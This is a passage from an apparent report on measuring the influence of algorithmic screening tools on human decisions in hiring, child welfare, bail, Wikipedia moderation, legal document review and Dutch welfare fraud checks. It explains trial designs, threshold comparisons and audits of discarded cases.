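Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI. They scored lower on both the language and the analytical parts of the test than those who picked a person. An employer that compared these two groups would wrongly conclude that AI interviews produce weaker candidates, when weaker candidates were more likely to choose the AI. A fair comparison can use only the groups that had no choice.

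The share of applicants who chose the AI interviewer, 78 per cent overall, may also depend on who asked them. At the company's offices, where recruiters asked, 69 per cent chose the AI. Among remote applicants, 82 per cent did. The AI phoned remote applicants who had not replied in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Convenience could also explain the gap, since remote applicants could have an AI interview almost immediately.

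Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes what Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi think would happen if employers treated an applicant's choice of interviewer as evidence. They used the trial's data to model three scenarios. If employers ignore the choice, applicants pick whichever interviewer makes them look better, and employers hire more people, including more poor matches. If employers consider the choice without applicants knowing, hiring becomes more accurate, but weaker applicants lose out. If both sides understand what the choice reveals, weaker applicants still do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

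These results come from a model and simulations, and the trial did not test them directly. Recruiters could not see whether remote applicants had chosen their interviewer. But the model suggests that if recruiters learn that stronger applicants tend to ask for a person, offering an AI interview could change their opinion of applicants who never spoke to the AI. The main comparison leaves out this influence.

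### A risk score for child-protection teams

A trial in a Colorado county shows that a tool can change who gets attention even if staff don't follow it. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a team of about five social workers decides whether to investigate the family. The trial tested a tool that gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. The tool relies mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and does not use the new allegation.

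Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised access to the score for 4,681 children over 17 months. They assigned whole households, and a family reported again stayed in its original group. If they had randomised each report separately, many families in the comparison group would eventually have had a score, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

Access to the score changed which children teams investigated, but the investigation figures alone did not show this. Teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they could see the score, and teams with access did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills also had hospital records, which showed that teams with access investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among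 children whose teams could see the score.

The teams' notes suggest how this happened. Looking up a family's history takes time, and the score summarised that history. Teams with the score seem to have spent more of the discussion on the new allegation and on what had changed in the family. If so, the tool worked by redirecting the teams' attention. An experiment that only swapped high scores for low ones could have missed this effect.

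The hospital records matter because the social workers did not create them. If Grimon and Mills had judged the tool by how many children later went into foster care, they could not have told whether the children were safer or the agency had just acted differently. The evidence that harm fell is not overwhelming. On an index combining six kinds of hospital visit, harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but the researchers had chosen only the six kinds of visit in advance, not the index.

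The trial randomised access, and teams did not have to look. They wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available. If access had no effect when nobody looked, then:

effect when consulted = effect of access ÷ share of decisions where staff consulted it

Dividing 0.05 by 0.73 gives about 0.07 standard deviations. The true figure may be slightly smaller, because some teams probably looked at the score without noting it. The 0.05 is more useful for an agency planning to make the tool optional, since its staff would sometimes ignore the tool too.

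A child-protection score had a more direct influence in another trial, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. In a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. In Colorado, high-scoring children did not receive more investigations or services. The trials differed in who saw the score and what they were deciding, so an agency can't assume a similar tool will affect its staff in the same way.

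### Staff who have already learned from the tool

In the Wisconsin, Colorado and Philippine trials, the same people handled cases with and without the AI, so differences in how strict they are don't bias the comparison. But staff may apply what they learned from the tool to the cases without it (Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect). The trial would then understate the tool's influence.

The opposite bias can also occur, making the tool look better than it is. Staff who get used to having the score summarise a family's history may become slower or more careless at looking it up themselves. Cases without the score would then get worse decisions than they did before the tool existed.

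Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using only first arrests, but the judge still saw many PSA reports during the trial. PSG's recruiters had worked with AI interviews for several weeks before the trial began. The cleanest solution is to randomise staff or whole offices, so that some never see the tool. This makes the trial much less precise. With ten offices in each group, for example, two or three unusually strict ones could produce a difference on their own. The trial also has to start before the tool is in general use, because after every recruiter has spent years with AI rankings, there is no one left to compare them with who hasn't used it.

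### Who agrees to a trial

Few organisations let researchers randomise which real cases get an AI output. Managers may think it wrong to withhold a tool they believe in, or may not want the result published if they doubt the tool. The law can also rule out some comparisons. Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so they estimated its performance indirectly. They concluded that social workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

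The trials that do take place may therefore come from unusually open or confident organisations. An employer whose recruiters were approving an AI's choices without reading them would be much less likely to invite researchers in. The trials also depend on close relationships between researchers and employers. PSG supplied the data for the interview trial but had no part in the analysis, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company and renewed a research partnership that gives access to future data, though these ties are no reason to reject the results.

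Sample size is another obstacle. With 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not have reliably detected a change of less than about 5 percentage points in the overall rate of cash bail. Jabarian and Henkel could detect a 1-point change in the rate of job offers because they had 53,660 applications in the two main groups. An employer that fills 30 posts a year can't run a useful trial alone. Most researchers without a willing partner have to look for natural experiments, such as those created by score thresholds and scoring faults.

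An agency that has already decided to buy a tool can still run a trial without permanently denying it to anyone. Installing software and training staff in every office usually takes months, so some offices must wait. If the agency randomizes the order, the offices still waiting form a comparison group whose staff have never used the tool. The comparison ends when the last office gets the tool, so the agency would have to start collecting outcomes before the first office gets it.

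## Natural experiments with score thresholds and scoring faults

In a *natural experiment*, a rule, a policy change or a mistake gives similar cases different treatment, and researchers compare the results afterwards. This can come close to a trial, even though the organisation never planned one. Screening software creates many natural experiments because it often turns a finely graded score into a yes-or-no flag and sometimes gets the score wrong.

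### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Suppose a benefits agency's software gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100 and puts a red flag on claims that score 70 or more. A claim that scores 70.1 is hardly more suspicious than one that scores 69.9, but only the first gets a flag. If caseworkers stop payment on 30 per cent of claims just below 70 and 45 per cent of claims just above, the flag is the likely reason for the difference. Statisticians call this method *regression discontinuity*:

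effect of the flag at the threshold = stop rate just above − stop rate just below

Few claims score within a tenth of a point of 70, so the analyst has to use a wider range and allow for the stop rate's trend across it. Suppose she uses scores from 65 to 75, where the stop rate rises by 1 percentage point for each point of score among both flagged and unflagged claims. The average stop rate is then 20 percentage points higher above the threshold than below it, but 5 of those points come from the higher scores. To remove them, she fits a line to the claims on each side and measures the gap between the lines at 70, which is 15 percentage points.

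The method assumes that nobody can control which side of the threshold a case lands on. Polish job-centre clerks who chose answers to get the profile they wanted would have broken this assumption. It also assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. If flagged claims also go to stricter caseworkers, the 15 points combine the effects of the flag and the caseworkers.

Even a sound result holds only near the threshold. A claim that scores 98 may look so suspicious that caseworkers would stop it without a flag, so the agency can't assume the 15 points hold for every flagged claim.

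### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers check recent edits and undo, or *revert*, the damaging ones. A tool called RCFilters puts coloured marks beside edits that a machine-learning model rates as likely to be damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) used the tool's thresholds to study 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

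The model scores each edit from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared edits within 0.03 of each of three thresholds. About 14 million edits fell near the lowest threshold, 2.3 million near the middle one and 395,000 near the highest, and they analysed a weighted sample of these. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. The table gives the midpoints of their estimates for the English edition.

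| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 5.7% | 17.3% | 11.6 points |
| "Likely damaging" | 25.1% | 47.4% | 22.3 points |
| "Very likely damaging" | 72.8% | 80.3% | 7.5 points |

The three jumps differ considerably, so a result from one threshold can't be applied to the others. The lowest flag probably has a larger effect on volunteers who see it than the table shows, because the tool displays it only to those who switch it on.

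The first assumption is safe because editors can hardly fine-tune their edits to score just under a threshold. The second is doubtful at the highest threshold because bots on some editions revert edits that score above it. Some of the 7.5 points may therefore come from bots rather than human decisions.

The jumps combine two kinds of influence. A flag may persuade a volunteer that an edit is bad, or it may only get her to open an edit that nobody would otherwise have checked. Records of reverts aren't enough to separate these, because an edit that stays up may have been read carefully or not read at all.

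The jumps may also overstate the flags' effect, because volunteers who deal with flagged edits have less time for edits just below the threshold. The same can happen with X-ray queues that share staff. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after it adopted the flags, but reverting varied too much over time for them to measure the overall change.

Volunteers have long been suspicious of people who edit without an account. The flags reduced the difference in treatment, because they had a larger effect on edits by account holders:

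| | "Maybe damaging": below → above | "Likely damaging": below → above |
|---|---|---|
| No account | 13.5% → 19.2% | 33.5% → 50.2% |
| Account | 4.6% → 14.3% | 15.5% → 44.5% |

The lowest flag narrowed one gap between newcomers and established editors but widened another among account holders. Most committed editors create a profile page early on, so not having one suggests that an account holder is new. For account holders without a profile page, the flag raised the revert rate from 5.6 to 18.1 per cent, compared with a rise from 4.0 to 7.4 per cent for those with one.

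The exact sizes deserve some caution. At the lowest threshold, the jump for all editors (11.6 points) is larger than the jump for people with accounts (9.7) or without them (5.7). The overall jump should fall between those of the two groups unless the mix of editors also changed at the threshold. The researchers fitted a separate model for each comparison, which may explain the mismatch.

They also checked whether a third editor later undid the revert, which would suggest that the volunteer had been wrong. For people without accounts, this happened to 3.1 per cent of reverts just below the middle threshold and 2.8 per cent just above it. The extra reverts did not raise the rate of objections, although the third editor may have seen the same flag.

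### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal risk alone scores 18 or more, the tool displays a flag, and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

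The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, leaving parts of a family's history out of the calculation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff had seen with scores recalculated from the records. A later, longer version (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) covers 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. The displayed score was too low for 53 per cent of them, too high for 24 per cent and right for only 22 per cent. Most errors were small, and only 10 per cent of cases were off by more than 5 points.

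Staff considered more than the displayed score. They investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports that had a displayed score between 11 and 15 but should have scored higher, and about 30 per cent of the other reports in that range. The two rates would have been about the same if staff had relied on the score alone. They also investigated around 30 per cent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores.

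It was less clear that they could correct scores that were too high. Among reports with similar displayed scores, those with inflated scores were no less likely to lead to an investigation than those with correct scores, except in the highest band. Which errors people correct may depend on the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high.

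The fault also removed flags far more often than it added them. Of 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 1,958 had none, yet staff investigated these about as often as the ones with a flag. Only 41 reports were flagged by mistake, so there is little evidence about supervisor approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports but 57 per cent of the wrongly flagged ones, and took this as a sign that staff could resist a wrong flag even when they needed a supervisor's permission. With so few cases, however, the 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points.

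The longer version is less favourable, estimating that staff investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and that fewer of those investigations led to help for the family. Needing a supervisor's approval may therefore have pushed staff into some unnecessary investigations, much as the Home Office's form may discourage caseworkers from rejecting a recommendation.

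The study can't show how much a wrong score changed a decision, because the fault did not affect families at random. It replaced information with zeros, so it could only affect families with some recorded history. When staff investigated reports whose scores were too low, the families were more likely to receive services than families with the same recalculated score and no error. The families with scores that were too low seem to have been at higher risk for reasons the score did not capture, and staff may have responded to those reasons. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), the social workers who investigate are not allowed to know the score, so it could not have directly influenced their decisions about services.

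Staff also took the tool into account. After its launch, they investigated 77 per cent of the reports that met the criteria for a flag, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of the rest, down from 61 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues found no similar change between two periods before the launch.

This is still the strongest field evidence that people can resist a faulty screen, but the staff had unusually good conditions for it. They had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and they could look up the family's records, which still had the correct values for the information the fault had turned to zero. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. For most reports they could decide themselves whether to investigate, and for flagged ones they could ask a supervisor, who often agreed.

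The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed the facts behind them, someone might have noticed the zeros, but staff might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. Fogliato and colleagues also can't tell whether people hired after 2016, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

Newer evidence from child welfare is consistent with the Allegheny result. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and did not know the context. Transcripts can miss influence that people don't mention, but these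 make it less likely that the Allegheny result was specific to one scoring fault.

### Separating a recommendation from a risk score

A flag usually signals both that a case is risky and that people should do something about it. A change in Kentucky's bail law makes it possible to separate the two. The state's courts used a points checklist, much simpler than modern AI, to predict whether an arrested person would miss court or be arrested again. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist, in which a pending charge adds seven points and a previous felony conviction adds one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An official phoned the judge and reported the risk level but not the points. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether the person had to post money to be released.

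In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation about people at high risk, and the risk checklist stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to measure how the recommendation affected judges' decisions beyond the effect of the risk prediction, which they could already hear.

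After the law, people just below the high-risk threshold were 12.7 points more likely to get release without money bail than people just above it. That gap can't all come from the recommendation. The risk label also changes between 13 and 14 points, and the share of people with a previous felony conviction jumps from around 40 to 60 per cent, because a checklist with whole-number points produces uneven groups. But both of those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes them:

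effect of the recommendation = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points

16 per cent of people just above the threshold were released without money bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40 per cent.

The law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points may come from judges learning the level in cases where they otherwise wouldn't have. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). The full effect of the label at the high-risk threshold could then be at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8). The 20 per cent of cases where judges were newly using the level could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves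 between 4.6 and 6.2 for the recommendation. This range doesn't account for sampling error, and the figures from before the law cover less than three months.

A simpler check supports the result. Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who scored zero on the checklist. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so judges learned nothing new from the label. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent, relative to the trend for high-risk cases.

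Albright's explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake, whereas an unnecessary detention stays hidden, as in the Wisconsin trial. In her model, the judge requires money bail if:

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detaining

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge gives a weight of 2 to detaining someone and 10 to being blamed for a bad release. She then requires money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10 per cent. If the law's recommendation shifts half the blame to the legislature, her cut-off rises to 20 per cent. She now releases a man with a 15 per cent risk without requiring money bail, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

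The data show that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the prediction it conveyed, but they don't show that blame was the reason. Judges may have felt that they ought to follow the legislature's wishes, or may have found it easier to agree because the law required a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some support for the blame explanation. It finds that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election, and returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards.

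The recommendation changed about 15 of every 100 decisions about low- and moderate-risk cases, even though judges still required money bail for roughly half of the people whom the law recommended releasing without it. The override rate therefore did not mean that the recommendation was weak. The legislature had also set an ambitious threshold, recommending release for scores below 14 points when a cutoff of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

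### How the three cases compare

The figures from Wikipedia, Allegheny County and Kentucky don't measure the same thing. The Wikipedia jumps include the effect of getting someone to look at an edit at all. In Allegheny County, a worker considered every report in the study, whatever its score. The Kentucky estimate leaves out the effect of the risk label. The difference between 22 points and 6 points therefore doesn't show that Wikipedia's volunteers defer to scores more than judges do.

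Access to evidence probably explains much of why Allegheny's staff coped so well with wrong scores. That access would not have protected them against the kind of influence Albright found, since Kentucky's judges had the same facts about each person before and after the law and still changed their decisions. The closest parallel in Allegheny was the requirement for a supervisor's approval, which also made it harder to disagree. Fogliato and colleagues found their main hint that staff had made mistakes by following the tool where this requirement applied.

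Overriding a tool doesn't always improve decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when overriding it.

### Finding thresholds and faults in an organisation's own logs

An organisation can start by listing everything that happens automatically when a score passes some value, such as a change of colour, a move to another queue or a demand for a second signature. It then needs the exact score and the threshold in force at the time of each decision. TeBlunthuis and colleagues had both, because Wikipedia's operators log past scores and record every change to the settings. A log that stores only the flag, or a score rounded to the nearest ten, is not enough.

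In hiring, this could answer a question that the pymetrics data left open. An employer that uses a cut-off of 0.5 could compare interview rates for applicants who scored 0.49 and 0.51. If it interviews 25 per cent of those who scored 0.51 and none of those who scored 0.49, the cut-off determines who can get an interview. If the rates are 25 and 23 per cent, recruiters are probably reading applications from both groups. Neither result would show much about how the employer treats applicants who scored 0.1.

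Before trusting a jump in decisions at the threshold, the analyst should check that cases don't pile up on one side of it, which would suggest that staff are adjusting the inputs. She should also check whether other facts about the cases jump there, as felony convictions did in Kentucky. Finally, she should look for jumps in decisions at scores where nothing is supposed to change, because if decisions jump as much at 60 as at the threshold of 70, the flag isn't the cause.

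Small organisations will struggle to estimate the flag's effect precisely. With 500 claims on each side of the threshold and a stop rate of about 30 per cent, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points after allowing for the trend. A past change in the threshold can help. If the agency raised it from 70 to 75 in April, claims scoring 72 lost their flags, while those scoring 68 stayed unflagged and those scoring 78 stayed flagged. The analyst can compare all three groups before and after the change. An agency that is free to set its threshold could also run a small trial by moving it up or down a few points at random each day.

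To find faults, the organisation can recalculate a sample of old scores and compare them with what staff saw. It has to use the information as it stood on the day of the original score, because records change. In Allegheny, some mismatches arose only because the roles of adults in a case had since changed. The organisation can also look for inputs that suddenly turn to zero and for reports of outages and software updates.

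The most useful faults are unrelated to the facts of the case. If a server failure hid the fraud score from every caseworker for two days, the claims from those days should be much like those from the same days in other weeks. The analyst can test this by trying to predict from the facts which cases the fault affected. Fogliato and colleagues predicted this noticeably better than chance, so they knew that Allegheny's fault was not random.

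The organisation should save a copy of the faulty scores and their inputs, then immediately repair the fault and reopen any decisions it may have affected. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce Allegheny's fault afterwards, so they could not work out what scores the faulty tool would have given to families from before its launch.

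## Audits of discarded cases and tests with planted cases

A threshold comparison gives evidence only about cases that scored close to the threshold, and a scoring fault gives evidence only about the cases it affected. Most cases that a screening stage discards are in neither group. An applicant who scored 0.1 gets no interview, so nobody learns whether a recruiter would have liked her or how she would have done in the job. An unflagged benefit claim gets paid, and if it was false, the agency may never find out.

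This *missing-outcome problem* can make a tool look good no matter what it discards. Suppose 95 per cent of the people an employer hires do well. That figure would be the same whether the software had discarded 500 suitable applicants or none.

Sarah Bana advises letting a small sample of rejected applicants through, which would show how they turned out. But to measure decision power, an auditor needs to know what a person would have decided about them, which only requires having someone read the files.

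### Drawing and judging the sample

The auditor lists every case the software discarded over some period, including those it ranked too low for anyone to reach. She then picks cases from the list at random. Choosing the ones that look odd might turn up more mistakes, but it would not let her estimate how many remain.

Reviewers judge the sampled cases as they would judge any others, with the same evidence and about the same time for each, but without seeing the software's score or ranking. If they know that every file is a reject, they may look for reasons to agree with the software, or try extra hard to catch it out. Mixing in cases that the software passed prevents both. The auditor then scales up the result:

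wrongly discarded cases ≈ all discarded cases × (sampled discards that reviewers would pass ÷ sampled discards)

"Wrongly" means only that people would have decided differently. The software may have been right about some of these cases.

Hiring is more complicated because applicants compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose the recruiter with 1,000 applicants interviews ten of the 50 on her shortlist. A colleague reads 50 of the 950 discarded files, mixed in with the shortlisted ones, and prefers one of the discarded applicants to the weakest of the ten interviewees. Even one in 50 would mean that about 19 of the 950 discarded applicants were better than the weakest interviewee, which is nearly twice the number of interviews she held. A single file is weak evidence, so the employer would want to repeat the audit for many vacancies.

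### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose software has discarded 100,000 cases, and reviewers read 300 of them without finding a mistake. If a share *p* of all the discards were mistakes, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* ≈ 0.01

At 95 per cent confidence, the error rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 1,000 wrongly discarded cases among the 100,000. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Lowering the limit to 100 cases would require a sample of 3,000 with no errors.

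If the reviewers do find mistakes, the estimate is still rough. Three mistakes in 300 files suggest 1,000 in total, but the true number could plausibly be from about 200 to 2,900. If mistakes are rarer, say one discard in 1,000, reviewers would need to read about 60,000 files to estimate the rate to within a quarter of its value.

*Stratified sampling*, which means dividing the discards into groups and sampling each separately, can reduce the work. Suppose 10,000 of the discards scored just below the cut-off and the other 90,000 scored much lower. Reviewers read 300 from each group and find nine mistakes in the first and none in the second. The first group therefore contains about 300 mistakes. The second could still contain up to 900, because the 1 per cent limit now applies to 90,000 cases. An auditor who sampled only the first group could therefore miss most of the mistakes. Reading more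 of the second group would probably help most, because finding no mistakes in another 2,700 cases would cut the limit from 900 to about 90.

When errors are rare, the reviewers' own mistakes matter too. If they wrongly pass one unsuitable case in every 100, a sample of 300 will contain about three apparent errors even if the software made none. A second reviewer should recheck the apparent errors, mixed with other files so that she can't tell which ones her colleague passed.

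### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers routinely run a version of this audit. In a large US lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and other documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, lawyers read those above a cut-off, and nobody reads the rest. In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the unread documents. The *elusion rate* is the share of the sample that is relevant.

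The elusion rate can be misleading alone. Suppose the software discards 180,000 documents and the elusion rate is 1 per cent, so the search missed about 1,800 relevant documents. Whether that is a good result depends on how many it found, which lawyers measure as *recall*:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + elusion rate × documents discarded)

If the lawyers found 15,000 relevant documents, recall is 89 per cent. If they found only 1,500, it is 45 per cent, and the search missed more than half of the relevant documents. An employer could make the same mistake when few applicants can do the job. If only five of 1,000 applicants are suitable and a filter discards all five, about 0.5 per cent of its discards are errors.

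A 2018 court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a US case about chicken prices, set out a careful form of the test. A lawyer who knew the case would judge 3,000 documents: 2,000 that the software had excluded, 500 that human reviewers had marked relevant and 500 that they had marked irrelevant. The lawyer would not know which group a document came from. The test could find mistakes by both the software and the first reviewers, and show which had lost more relevant documents.

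### Random checks on Dutch student grants

In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents can get about €200 more a month in grants. Between 2012 and 2023, officials visited almost 27,000 of these students to check where they lived, and accused almost 10,000 of fraud (DutchNews.nl, 2024). DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk score to help choose whom to visit. The score used fixed rules instead of AI, but the same audit works for either.

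After journalists reported that nearly all the students whom a group of lawyers had defended in these cases had a migration background, DUO commissioned an outside analysis. Those students had all been accused and had all found a lawyer, so they could not show how DUO treated everyone else. The analysis, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing bias"), sets out how the score worked:

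risk score = weight for type of course × (points for age and distance from parents + points for discrepancies in registration)

The weight was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those living near their parents generally got more points. DUO's staff then worked through a list for each region, usually from the highest score down, until they had as many names as the contractors could visit. Staff could depart from the order, and they left out some students, such as those in student houses.

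On 1 February 2014, 248,650 students received the grant, and staff selected 2,810 of them for a check. DUO found unlawful use in 38.9 per cent of the students it selected that year. It also checked a random sample of 387 students and found unlawful use in 3.6 per cent. The rate among selected students was therefore about 11 times the rate in the random sample. A random sample of 293 vocational students in 2017 gave a similar figure, 3.8 per cent.

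The random sample also gives a rough idea of how many unlawful grants the selection missed. A rate of 3.6 per cent among all 248,650 students would mean about 9,000 unlawful grants, of which the checks would have uncovered about 1,100. The sample contained only about 14 unlawful cases, so the true total could plausibly be between 5,000 and 15,000. DUO's auditors also took an extra sample from the four lowest risk categories, and the estimate would need adjusting if the 387 sampled students include that group.

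DUO probably missed about seven in eight cases, but it would be unfair to blame the score for most of those misses. Even if all 2,810 checks had found unlawful use, they would have uncovered only about a third of the 9,000 cases.

### Separating the score from the staff

The 38.9 per cent success rate reflects both the score and the staff's selections. A follow-up, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), gives the number of students selected from each risk group in 2014. Staff selected about 5.6 per cent of the students whom the profile rated high-risk and 0.4 per cent of those it rated low-risk. These rates are approximate because the group counts add up to 3,180 instead of 2,810.

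The fifteenfold difference may overstate the score's influence, because staff were also considering some of the same facts themselves. Students registered in the same postcode area as their parents, but at a different address, had risk scores 3.7 times the average and were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a home visit. Algorithm Audit suggests that this was because staff had written instructions to look for students living near their parents, even though the score already included that distance. Some of these students would have got a visit without any score.

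DUO could have separated the score's contribution from that of its staff's judgement by visiting a random selection of high-scoring students as well as the ones its staff picked. If unlawful use had been equally common in both groups, the staff's judgement would have added nothing to the score. DUO could also have given some staff the lists without scores to measure how much the scores influenced their choices.

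The random samples did make it possible to test the three criteria. Unlawful use was clearly more common at some distances from the parental home, but age made no reliable difference. Type of course mattered in the 2014 sample but not in the 2017 one. DUO had therefore used age and type of course for over a decade without good evidence for either. Both may still help predict unlawful use, because the two samples together contained only about 25 unlawful cases, too few to compare several categories. DUO had drawn the samples mainly to estimate how much money it was losing and how well its checks worked.

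DUO set the weights in 2010 by studying 934 students, but left no record of how it chose those students. If investigators had picked them because they looked suspicious, the study would have reproduced the investigators' existing ideas about who cheats. An agency that checks one group more often will also find more unlawful use there, and may take this as a reason to raise that group's score, which leads to even more checks.

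### Who got the visits

Statistics Netherlands later supplied figures on students' origins. The table shows the share of students in 2014 with a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Group | Non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 22.0% |
| Rated high-risk by the profile | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check by staff | 63.2% |
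| Found to have used the grant unlawfully | 86.3% |

The profile did not use origin, but these students were more likely to take vocational courses and live near their parents. The largest increase came afterwards, when staff chose whom to check, so an audit of the score alone would have missed it. Staff could see each student's name, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It pointed to the working instructions as a possible cause but did not investigate how the difference arose.

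The last row doesn't show that students with a non-European background broke the rules more often, even though visits to them more often ended in a finding of unlawful use. Staff had picked which students to visit in each group, and the visits themselves may have been biased. The random sample avoids the first problem but was too small to compare groups. To have a good chance of detecting even a doubling in the rate of unlawful use between groups, from 3 to 6 per cent, DUO would have needed to check more than 2,000 students at random, close to the total number of checks it made that year.

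*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for agencies that have no data on origin. The tool sorts people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for clusters that the profile rates high-risk unusually often. For DUO, it found a cluster with many vocational students living near their parents, which matched the figures on origin. The tool doesn't need data on outcomes to find a heavily targeted group, but without such data it can't estimate how many low-scoring students broke the rules.

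After the journalists' reports, education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf ordered DUO to suspend the algorithm and check only a random sample of students, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. At the 2014 rates, 1,000 random checks would find about 36 unlawful grants, compared with about 390 from 1,000 selected ones. But every random check adds to what DUO knows about students in general. An agency could get some of both benefits by setting aside a fixed share of its checks, say one in five, for a random sample.

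The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. DUO had re-examined the profile after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but had checked only for direct discrimination and found none.

### Welfare checks in Amsterdam and Sweden

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that might contain mistakes, so that staff could investigate them. MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that the city had tried it on live applications in 2023. The city dropped Smart Check after it did no better than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

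Comparing a model with caseworkers is a sensible way to decide whether to replace one with the other, but the comparison covers only applications that at least one of them picked for investigation. If both tend to pass over the same kind of application, they will miss the same mistakes and look equally good. To find those mistakes, a city has to investigate a random sample of the applications that neither picked.

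Sweden's social insurance agency also uses models to flag people for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes three years of requests for information about them. The agency would not disclose how many people the models had flagged, or whether it had trained them on random samples, saying that fraudsters could use the answers to game the system. It even refused to provide information it had already published in its annual reports.

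The agency's concern is reasonable for the facts that raise or lower a score, since a fraudster could use those to avoid a flag. It is much weaker for the results of a random sample, because knowing that 3 per cent of unflagged claims contain a serious mistake doesn't help anyone write a false claim that avoids a flag. An agency could publish that figure, with the number of claims it checked, and keep the model's workings secret.

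### Posts that the software never flagged

Social media platforms use a related method called *prevalence sampling*. They sample views of content at random, have people judge whether each post breaks the rules, and estimate the share of all views that go to posts that do. For the third quarter of 2020, for example, Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. At that rate, a sample of 300 views would contain no hate speech about three-quarters of the time, so platforms need very large samples.

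Sampling views makes a threat that a million people saw far more likely to enter the sample than one that three people saw. That makes sense for measuring how much harmful content people come across, but decision power concerns how many cases the software settled, so the auditor should give every post the same chance of selection. She should also sample only posts that the software never flagged, because a general prevalence figure includes posts that are waiting for a moderator and posts that a moderator read and left up.

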